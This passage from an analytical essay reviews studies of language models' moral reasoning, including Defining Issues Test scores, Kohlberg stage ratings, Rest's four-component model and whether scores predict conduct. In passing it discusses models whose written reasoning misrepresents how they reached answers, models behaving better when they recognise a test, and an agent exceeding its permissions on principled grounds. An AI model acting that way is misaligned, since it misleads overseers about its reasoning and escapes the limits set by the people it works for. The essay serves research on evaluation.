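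Kasat and colleagues also go too far in saying that the prompt doesn't matter and that postconventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out". The average stage rose from 5.20 with the plain question to 5.61 with the philosopher role. The rise isn't statistically significant, but it's larger than the whole difference between dilemmas. They also didn't try a prompt that might lower the stage, such as asking the model to answer as someone who cares only about money.

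### How far to trust the stages

The 86 percent figure is probably too low. According to the appendix, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout gave any stage 4 answers, each in about 11 percent of cases, and no model gave a lower one. That would put about 98 percent of all answers at stage 5 or 6. The models' averages support the higher figure, because they come to 5.38 overall, while the percentages in the table give only 5.12.

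The judge is a bigger concern. The researchers checked it by comparing judges based on GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, which gave average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. Similar averages don't show that the judges agreed about particular answers. Suppose two judges each put 40 percent of the answers at stage 6 and the rest at stage 5. Both would average 5.4, but if they picked their stage 6 answers independently, they would agree only 52 percent of the time. No human rated the answers, and all three judges had been through the kind of training that the researchers suspect teaches models to talk about principles, so they could have taken lofty language as a sign of a high stage.

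In a study of models in the role of teachers, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) gave 14 models 88 open-ended dilemmas about school life in English and Chinese. Nine human experts voted on which of Kohlberg's three levels each answer showed. The researchers concluded that the models were good at abstract moral reasoning but struggled with emotionally complex situations. Models with stronger reasoning abilities reached higher levels, and results differed between the two languages. These findings make it less likely that the judges in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* mistakenly assigned the models high stages, though style can impress human experts too.

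The human column in the table is also rough. Kasat and colleagues credit their baseline to the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare but did not assign Kohlberg stages. Better figures would probably still leave a large gap, because the claim that most adults reason conventionally in interviews is well supported. But the judge never scored answers from people. If it also put ordinary people's written answers at stage 5, much of the gap would disappear.

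Two of the study's statistics are unreliable. One is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. In one figure, the models' divergence from the human baseline ranges from 0.20 to 0.76, but in another it is above 0.60 for every model. Applying the usual formula to the stages in the appendix gives about 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen3-235B, and these two values together fit neither range.

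The other statistic is an intraclass correlation, which the researchers report as above 0.90 for every model and describe as near-robotic consistency. It compares one source of variation with the total, so it is undefined when every answer is at the same stage, as with Qwen3-32B (stage 5) and Qwen3-235B (stage 6). A caption in the appendix also describes DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation as notably low. The narrow range of averages across the dilemmas is better evidence of consistency.

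### Does it show imitation?

Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, and they call this moral ventriloquism. If the raters in RLHF and similar training like answers about rights, dignity and preventing harm, a model will learn to produce that language whenever it is given a dilemma, whether or not those principles affect its decision. They present this as a hypothesis and say that confirming it would require looking inside the models.

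It's a plausible account of where the language comes from. But the high stages themselves are weak evidence that anything is missing behind it.

The researchers expected models that really reason to resemble the average adult, with most answers at stage 4, but a group of moral philosophers would fail this test too. The models also show no progression from stage 2 to stage 6, but this matters little because they are finished products that learned from adults' writing.

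Uniformity across dilemmas is no better a sign of imitation. Kohlberg thought that a person reasons at much the same stage whatever the problem, so on his theory a genuine stage 5 reasoner would also look uniform. Such uniformity is more surprising on Rest's view that people mix several kinds of thinking. But the models gave different verdicts on different dilemmas, so the researchers' claim that their outputs were identical is misleading.

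They also admit that the argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what companies train models to value. A model would write stage 5 answers whether it had learned to care about fairness or only to talk about it.

Their partial answer is a comparison with Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which they assume received less moral training. They report that it had a sparser moral vocabulary and a lower average stage than its general-purpose counterparts. The vocabulary result fits their hypothesis, but the stage result doesn't, because the coding model averaged 5.33 and Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model closest to it in size, averaged 5.00. A better control would be a model trained on text but not yet with RLHF. If it wrote at lower stages and the version with RLHF wrote at stage 5, we would know that RLHF supplied the language, but not whether it supplied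 anything else.

### Why the two tests disagree

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.33 in free text, equivalent to two stage 5 answers for every stage 6 answer, but its DIT score was 35, only a little above chance. The two measures also differ sharply in how much results vary between dilemmas. In the 2023 DIT results, three models averaged 46 points more on the Timmy story than on the prisoner story, while free-text averages for the six dilemmas were within a third of a stage of each other.

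Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. The judge gives a whole answer one main stage, but the DIT divides ten points among four items. Suppose a model writes that Heinz should steal the drug because a life matters more than property, then discusses his love for his wife, the law and the druggist's livelihood. A judge could reasonably label this stage 5. If the model ranked the matching DIT items in the same order, only the first would be postconventional, and the P score would be 40. An answer that is mostly about principles and one that barely puts them first can also get the same stage, so a single label hides differences between stories. The judges recorded a secondary stage for borderline answers, which could help show how often this happens.

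This can't explain everything. Any respondent who always ranks a postconventional item first scores at least 40, and all three of the 2023 models averaged below that on the prisoner and Webster stories, so they must often have ranked something else first. Kasat and colleagues used neither story, and Heinz is the only dilemma that clearly appears in both sets.

Another possible reason is that the DIT requires the respondent to fill in the rest of someone else's argument. A model writing freely can state a familiar argument in familiar words, but it may not recognize the same argument when a DIT item only hints at it. Companies also train chatbots heavily on written answers, and probably much less on ranking 12 fragments. If this is the main reason, DeepSeek-R1's low score reflects an unfamiliar task more than a lack of principled arguments.

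The form of the task can greatly affect how many relevant considerations a model raises. In *MoReBench* (2026), by Chiu and colleagues, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and models then wrote analyses without seeing the list. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists. Claude Opus 4.6's analyses scored 70.9 percent on the philosophers' points, while its lists captured 89.0 percent of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53.5 and 86.2 percent. So when a model leaves a consideration out of an analysis, that doesn't show it couldn't have thought of it.

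However, a model can capture more of the philosophers' points just by listing more of its own. Even a model with three billion parameters captured 81.2 percent, so list-writing barely separates the weakest model from the strongest. Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. After they had models rewrite 44 percent of the criteria in more general terms, the average score for the same free-form analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. How well a model seems to reason about morality can therefore depend on how the criteria are worded.

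### Giving both tests to the same models

A study would have to give both tasks to the same versions of the same models to find out whether picking and writing measure the same thing. So far, only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o have both a published DIT score and a free-text stage from *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, and the companies may have updated the models between studies. GPT-4o averaged 5.22 in free text, slightly below DeepSeek-R1, but it scored higher on the DIT in both studies that tested it. The free-text difference is about two labels out of 18, which is too small to be a real reversal.

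Both tasks should use the same stories. Each model would first explain what the character should do and then, in a fresh conversation, rate and rank the items. If the model saw the items before writing its explanation, it could borrow from them.

The essays also need a score like the P score. Human raters who don't know which respondent wrote an answer could list its considerations, sort them into the three schemas, and judge how much weight the answer gives to each. These weights would give a percentage for postconventional considerations. Stage labels won't work, because if every model gets a 5 or 6, the labels vary too little to correlate with anything. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take around 30 models.

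People should complete both tasks as well. The human pattern comes largely from spoken interviews, and people might look more principled in short written answers. Without human results on the same tasks, we can't say how unusual the models' pattern is.

Another check would be to show a model its own essay and ask which of the 12 items best express what it wrote. If it chose postconventional items here but not in the ordinary DIT, it would have understood the items, and its lower score would come from how it weighs them. If it matched the items to its essay badly, it probably scored low because it didn't understand them.

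### When nobody lists the considerations

Ranking items and writing about Heinz both start from a situation that somebody has already reduced to its moral essentials. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a similar complaint about moral tests for models in general, which mostly check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six models without this help. They asked each model to identify the morally relevant features of each story, weigh them, say why they matter, reach an overall judgment, and say what further information would help. Members of the public then compared pairs of answers, without being told which system had written them, and said which did each task better.

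In the first experiment, the researchers used 12 short stories from earlier studies. No model did significantly worse than non-expert people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. For the second experiment, they had GPT-4o remove morally loaded wording from unpublished stories, and used versions that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these stories, three of the six models did worse than people at identifying the relevant features.

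The researchers estimated each system's strength from the comparisons. The table shows how often, based on those estimates, raters would prefer the model's answer to the human one on identifying relevant features. A dash means no significant difference.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
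| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

The change that Kilov and colleagues call a striking reversal was substantial for Claude, but the other differences were modest, and Claude would still score higher than a person in two comparisons out of five. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a judgment. So the weakness was mainly in noticing what matters and how much, and less in arguing from it.

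The experiments don't isolate the effect of burying the facts in extra detail, because the stories changed as well. The older stories may have been in the models' training data, which would have helped only in the first experiment. Testing each new story with and without the extra detail would separate the two effects. GPT-4o's rewriting may also have suited GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI, better than the models whose performance dropped.

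For each story, the researchers chose the best of several human answers, partly for how extensive and persuasive it was, but used the first answer from each model. The models were therefore compared with a higher standard than an ordinary person's answer, which makes their success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second weaker evidence against them. The earlier paper *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* found that people rated a model's written moral evaluations above those of other people, and polished writing may have influenced the raters here too.

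Professional philosophers, who tend to do very well on the DIT, did no better than lay people on the new stories. Only nine philosophers gave answers, and members of the public rated the answers, so the result isn't strong evidence against philosophical training. But it's a reason to doubt that the DIT and these comparisons measure the same skill.

The DIT can't detect the weakness that Kilov and colleagues found, because it gives respondents the considerations and asks only that they rank them. Timmy's story already presents the bug and the wedding as a conflict, and the items mention the customers' rights. In ordinary work, a model with a P score of 90 could miss the moral problem if the bug appeared in the ninth of 40 messages, between a lunch order and a change of meeting room, with nothing to flag it.

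A researcher could test this with a version of the DIT that gives a model Timmy's whole inbox, asks what he should do next, and only later shows the 12 items. If the model overlooked the bug at first but then ranked the customers' rights at the top, its P score would have come from seeing the list.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, draws a more general distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand."

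The first difficulty Haas and colleagues raise is that a model may have read the standard moral problems along with commentary on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that summarises their paper, calls this the facsimile problem, in which an answer copied from patterns in the training data can look just like one the model worked out. Haas and colleagues therefore want new problems designed to detect when a model is only matching patterns. Kasat and colleagues' six classic dilemmas are poorly suited to this.

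The second difficulty is that moral judgments depend on some details and not others. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant detail changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does, so the researchers propose running each problem many times while varying both kinds of detail. They also want to vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in short open replies and in multiple choice.

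The third is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so no single answer key, including the DIT's, will do everywhere.

Zhu and Lazar think that recent sceptics have overstated the evidence that models reason badly about morality, but they accept that their own results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. A model can also have moral competence and fail to show it, so DeepSeek-R1's low DIT score doesn't prove that it lacks this competence, just as its stage 5 essays don't prove that it has it.

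By this standard the DIT is better than a test that records only verdicts, because it also records which considerations the model ranks as most important. But the ranking doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A model may rank the customers' rights first because it has reasoned about what the bug could do to them, or because it has learned to favour any sentence containing "rights".

Altering the story could separate these explanations. In one version of Timmy's dilemma, the bug would only display a logo in the wrong colour, without exposing customer data. A respondent who is reasoning about the situation should no longer rank the item about customers' rights first, while one who is responding to the wording would keep it there and get the same P score as before. Another version would change only Timmy's name and the day of the wedding, which should not affect the ranking. People would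 have to take the altered versions too, because some graduate students may also rank rights first out of habit.

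## Does a high score predict good conduct?

In people, a high score predicts good conduct only weakly. In the largest meta-analysis described below, the correlation between moral reasoning and most kinds of behaviour is a little over 0.2, so many people behave better or worse than their moral reasoning would suggest.

None of the DIT studies of models described so far relates the scores to conduct. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the DIT and also tested its safety, but one model isn't enough to establish a correlation. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat and colleagues came closer by checking whether 13 models' choices matched the reasons they gave. But the models were only choosing what someone in a story should do, and a model that gives the right answer about Heinz can still mislead a customer.

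### How strong is the link in people?

In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed research relating moral reasoning to delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behaviour. He contrasted the view that needs and ingrained tendencies drive what people do with the view that moral action is essentially rational. He concluded that the studies seemed to support the second view overall, but with qualifications in each area. He also wanted researchers to be clearer about what counts as consistency between moral thought and action.

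Rest and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour had a statistically significant link with the DIT score. If there were no link, we would expect two or three. But this count doesn't show how strong the link is. If each result came from 100 people, a true correlation of about 0.24 would make 32 of the 47 significant on average. With 50 people, the correlation would have to be about 0.34. The true figure would be lower if researchers tended not to publish studies that found no link.

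Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, updated Blasi's review with studies published up to 2013, combining 151 studies spanning 71 years. They covered moral development in general, not only the DIT. Moral development correlated above 0.20 with altruism, real-life behaviour and resistance to conformity, and less with honesty. The correlation didn't depend on the participants' demographics or the researchers' methods. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo call the effect medium rather than low, and think it justifies teaching moral reasoning to improve behaviour.

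A correlation in this range can support a teaching programme even though it predicts individual behaviour poorly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour associated with the score, which is 4 percent for a correlation of 0.2 and 9 percent for 0.3. If both measures follow bell curves and the correlation is 0.3, the higher scorer of two people picked at random will behave better about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

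The gaps between models' scores are often too small to predict much about conduct, even if everything known about people carried over to models. In English, GPT-4 scored 55.68 and ChatGPT scored 48.09. Suppose two people had those scores, scores were spread as widely as among the graduate students in the 1999 study, and the correlation between score and conduct was 0.3. The person with GPT-4's score would then behave better than the other about 55 percent of the time.

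The DIT isn't unusually bad at predicting conduct. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, analysed 111 studies of moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Moral identity correlated with behaviour at 0.22, and they concluded that it predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do.

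Part of the difficulty may be the kind of behaviour that researchers measure. Rest's group says its theory is most useful for macromorality, which shows up mainly in elections, referendums and other activity that affects public policy. Honesty in everyday dealings belongs more to micromorality, which may partly explain its weaker link with test scores. But altruism is often face-to-face too, and its link with scores was as strong as the others.

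### Rest's four components

Rest thought that judgment was only one of four things a person needs to act well. The others are sensitivity, motivation and character. The table applies all four to Timmy's choice between the bug and the wedding, and to a model doing his job.

| Component | What Timmy has to do | How a model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Notice that the bug puts customers at risk | Overlook the bug in a long list of messages |
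| Judgment | Work out that he ought to fix it | Conclude that the customers can wait |
| Motivation | Put that conclusion ahead of what he would like to do | Put finishing its assigned task first |
| Character | Keep working while his friends call to ask where he is | Drop the fix after one failed attempt or one complaint |

The Center for Ethical Education at the University of Notre Dame describes the last component as taking several steps towards a moral goal and persevering to the end.

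The DIT measures only judgment, so someone can get a high score and still behave badly because they fall short on one of the other three components of moral behavior. According to Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, even a professional with a strong sense of responsibility may miss a moral problem or fail to carry out an effective response. The DIT also doesn't test whether people know what their profession expects of them, such as monitoring one another's conduct. Bebeau reports that professionals sent for ethics instruction after disciplinary action often couldn't describe these expectations accurately.

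A difference in judgment can produce a smaller difference in conduct, because conduct also depends on the other components. Suppose that acting well requires all four, that they are independent, and that sensitivity, motivation and character each work 70 percent of the time. If one person's judgment is right 90 percent of the time and another's is right 60 percent of the time, the first will act well 31 percent of the time and the second 21 percent, so a 30-point difference in judgment produces a 10-point difference in conduct.

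The observed correlations are about as low as we would expect from Rest's four-component model. If conduct were the sum of four independent and equally important components, each would correlate with it at 0.5. Imperfect measurement lowers that figure. The DIT's reliability is about 0.8, and a measure based on one or two observed acts might have a reliability of 0.4. The expected correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.28. This doesn't confirm Rest's choice of components, since any three other influences of the same strength would give the same result.

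Rest and his colleagues also looked for people in whom the link between moral judgment and action should be stronger. Some respondents rank principled items highly and then choose an action that has little to do with them. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development calculates a "utilizer score", which measures how well the items someone ranks as most important match the action they choose. Ranking the customers' rights first, for example, matches keeping Timmy at his desk but not sending him to the wedding. In *Describing and Testing a Moderator of the Moral Judgment and Action Relationship*, Thoma, Rest and Davison (1991) reanalysed five studies and found that moral judgment was more closely related to action in people with higher utilizer scores. The pattern was similar across ages, levels of education and kinds of behaviour. They see this as consistent with the view that judgment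 is necessary but not sufficient for moral action.

Researchers could calculate the same score for a model, since they already ask for both a verdict and a ranking.

### The other three components in a model

Sensitivity has the clearest counterpart in a model, which can detect or miss a moral problem in the material it is working on. Kilov and colleagues already tested something close to this with stories that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts.

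Motivation is harder to apply to models, because it's unclear whether they want anything. Researchers can still test for it by setting up a conflict between a moral consideration and something else the model has learned to pursue, such as completing the task or satisfying the user, and recording which one prevails. The analogy to human motivation is weaker on stability. Over their careers, the admired dentists whom Bebeau describes came to see community service as something they must do, whereas a company can quickly change a chatbot's priorities by adding a sentence to its instructions.

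People need character because doing the right thing can be frightening, tiring or expensive. A model that reports its user's fraud doesn't risk its job. When a model fails to follow through, it is more likely because it loses track of a long task, gives in when a user objects, or doesn't have the tools it needs. Most of these are failures of capability, and capability also helps a model carry out a bad plan, as perseverance does for people.

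A model can also behave well without good judgment. Bebeau makes this point about people, who may conform to professional norms without having reflected on them. Similarly, a chatbot may refuse to help with a fraud because its company trained it to refuse such requests, or a separate filter may block its answer. Its conduct would then be good whatever its P score, which would weaken the correlation further.

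Bebeau (2002), in *The defining issues test and the four component model*, argues that measuring only moral judgment ignores important aspects of moral functioning, and recommends separate measures of all four components. Such measures already exist for dental students. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) uses records from 385 students, including transcribed answers for sensitivity, scores for judgment and motivation from before and after an ethics course, and performance scores for the fourth component, which the students' programme calls implementation. Comparable measures for models would show whether a high-scoring model that behaved badly had failed to identify the moral problem or had identified it and behaved badly anyway.

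### Do models' choices match their reasons?

Kasat and colleagues compared the stage of reasoning in each answer with the action the answer recommended. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when two sets of categories are unrelated, to 1, when one fully determines the other. The value was 0.61 over all the models, which they interpret as broad agreement between reasons and actions.

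Three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave a stage 5 or 6 justification for an action that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this mismatch moral decoupling. It was smallest in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which both reason at length before answering. Qwen3-80B had the second-highest average stage of the 13 models, so a high stage didn't guarantee that a model's actions matched its justifications.

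These mismatches probably aren't inconsistencies. Kohlberg recognised that people can defend either choice at any stage. In their figures, Kasat and colleagues divide actions into rule-breaking and rule-following and treat rule-breaking as the principled choice. In the story about whether a doctor should tell the truth, almost all the answers followed the rule. A model could coherently give a stage 5 reason for following that rule, such as that patients have a right to know.

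The choice of dilemma also had a large effect. Only the Heinz and lifeboat stories produced a real mixture of actions. Nearly all the answers favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise stories, and answers to the doctor story also varied little, so the stage of the reasoning could hardly have made a difference in those four. According to the captions, the nature of the dilemma drives the choice and the stage doesn't determine it, which is hard to reconcile with an association of 0.61.

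A value of 0.61 seems too high for this way of classifying actions. The appendix puts nearly all the answers at stage 5 or 6. If all of them were, and "near-universal" means at least 95 percent, then given the average stage for each dilemma, Cramér's V couldn't exceed about 0.45, even if stage and action corresponded perfectly on Heinz and the lifeboat. The published figure may come from a different classification, perhaps one that assigned a stage to each action. If so, it depends on a language model's opinion of which actions are typical of which stage.

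Even a sound version of this analysis would be closer to a utilizer score than to a measure of conduct. It would still be useful, because if a model's reasons don't affect its verdict on a one-paragraph story, we have little reason to expect them to affect what it does in a long task.

### Could the link be tighter in models?

There is a reasonable argument that a model's answers should predict its actions better than a person's answers do. A person may fill in a questionnaire months before the act it is meant to predict, and that act may involve fear, money or other people. A model ranks the items and acts in a task the same way, by writing text one piece at a time, and its action is often a line of text that a program carries out. On Rest's account, judgment should also predict conduct better when the other components are reliable. In the earlier calculation, if the other three each worked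 95 percent of the time instead of 70, the 30-point difference in judgment would produce a 26-point difference in conduct.

Even if the same process produces a model's answers and its actions, the two may not reflect the same priorities. Companies can train a model to answer moral questions on one set of examples and to use software tools on another, and what it learns about moral questions may not affect how it uses the tools. A model's stated reasons may not even explain its answers. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) that found models' written reasoning often misrepresents how they arrived at their answers.

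Context is a bigger problem. King's letter reversed ChatGPT's verdict on the escaped prisoner, and personas change models' answers to moral questionnaires. If context also changes their actions, a questionnaire given in one context may be a poor predictor of conduct in another.

Even if models' answers match their conduct more closely than people's do in any given context, the published scores could still be useless for predicting what a model does at work. Suppose model A has a P score of 60 under ordinary instructions and 30 when told to act as a hard-nosed sales agent, while model B scores 50 and 45. Suppose too that each model's conduct matches its score perfectly within each context. A company that tested both under ordinary instructions would choose A for its sales desk, where A would behave worse than B.

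To reduce this problem, researchers could give the DIT with the same instructions that the model will have during the task. They should run the test and the task in separate conversations. Otherwise, a model that has just ranked customers' rights first may act on them only because the test is still in its context.

### What would a proper test need?

A study of whether DIT scores predict models' conduct would need many more models than the DIT studies have used. A study needs about 85 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. The largest DIT studies of models had seven, and with seven even a correlation of 0.7 isn't statistically significant. The models would also have to be quite different from one another, because 85 versions of four chatbots would provide far less information than 85 separately trained models.

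The researchers should publish their tasks, prompts and scoring rules before they collect any data. Otherwise, with 20 measures of behaviour and two indices (P and N2), they would have 40 correlations to choose from, and about two would be significant by chance. They would still want several measures, because moral behaviour isn't a single thing. *Moral Judgment, Self-Understanding, and Moral Actions* (Derryberry and Thoma, 2005) studied 167 college students and found three forms of moral action that were related to moral judgment in different ways.

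For models, one task could test whether an agent admits a mistake that its user would never discover. Another could ask it to divide a scarce resource between its user and strangers, which is closer to the macromoral questions the DIT covers. Each task would need many variations, because a single scenario would be as unreliable as a single dilemma. The tasks should also look like ordinary work, so the model doesn't recognise them as tests and behave unusually well. Kasat and colleagues suggest pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the action that follows from the model's stated reasons, and researchers could build the same conflict into a task.

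The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as good conduct, which is difficult because the DIT's highest schema treats rules as open to challenge. Kasat and colleagues even counted rule-breaking as the principled choice. But a company may want an agent with access to its systems to stay within its permissions even when the agent has a principled argument for exceeding them. If the researchers counted that restraint as good conduct, a high P score could predict worse behaviour. They could score the tasks once for respecting permissions and once for protecting the people affected, to see whether the two scores diverge.

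Finally, the researchers would have to control for general capability. A weak model may rank the items badly because it can't keep track of them, and may also fail the tasks because it can't follow the instructions. If P scores and conduct correlate at 0.3, and each correlates with capability at 0.5, then controlling for capability reduces the correlation between P scores and conduct to 0.07. A researcher who left out capability would report a correlation as strong as the one in people, even though capability accounted for most of it.

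A training experiment could test the link between score and conduct more directly than any correlation. A researcher could take two copies of one model, train the first to rank postconventional items higher and the second on an unrelated ranking task, and then give both the same work. If the first copy's P score rose by 20 points and its conduct stayed the same, this would show that, at least in that model, the score can change without a change in the behaviour it is supposed to predict.
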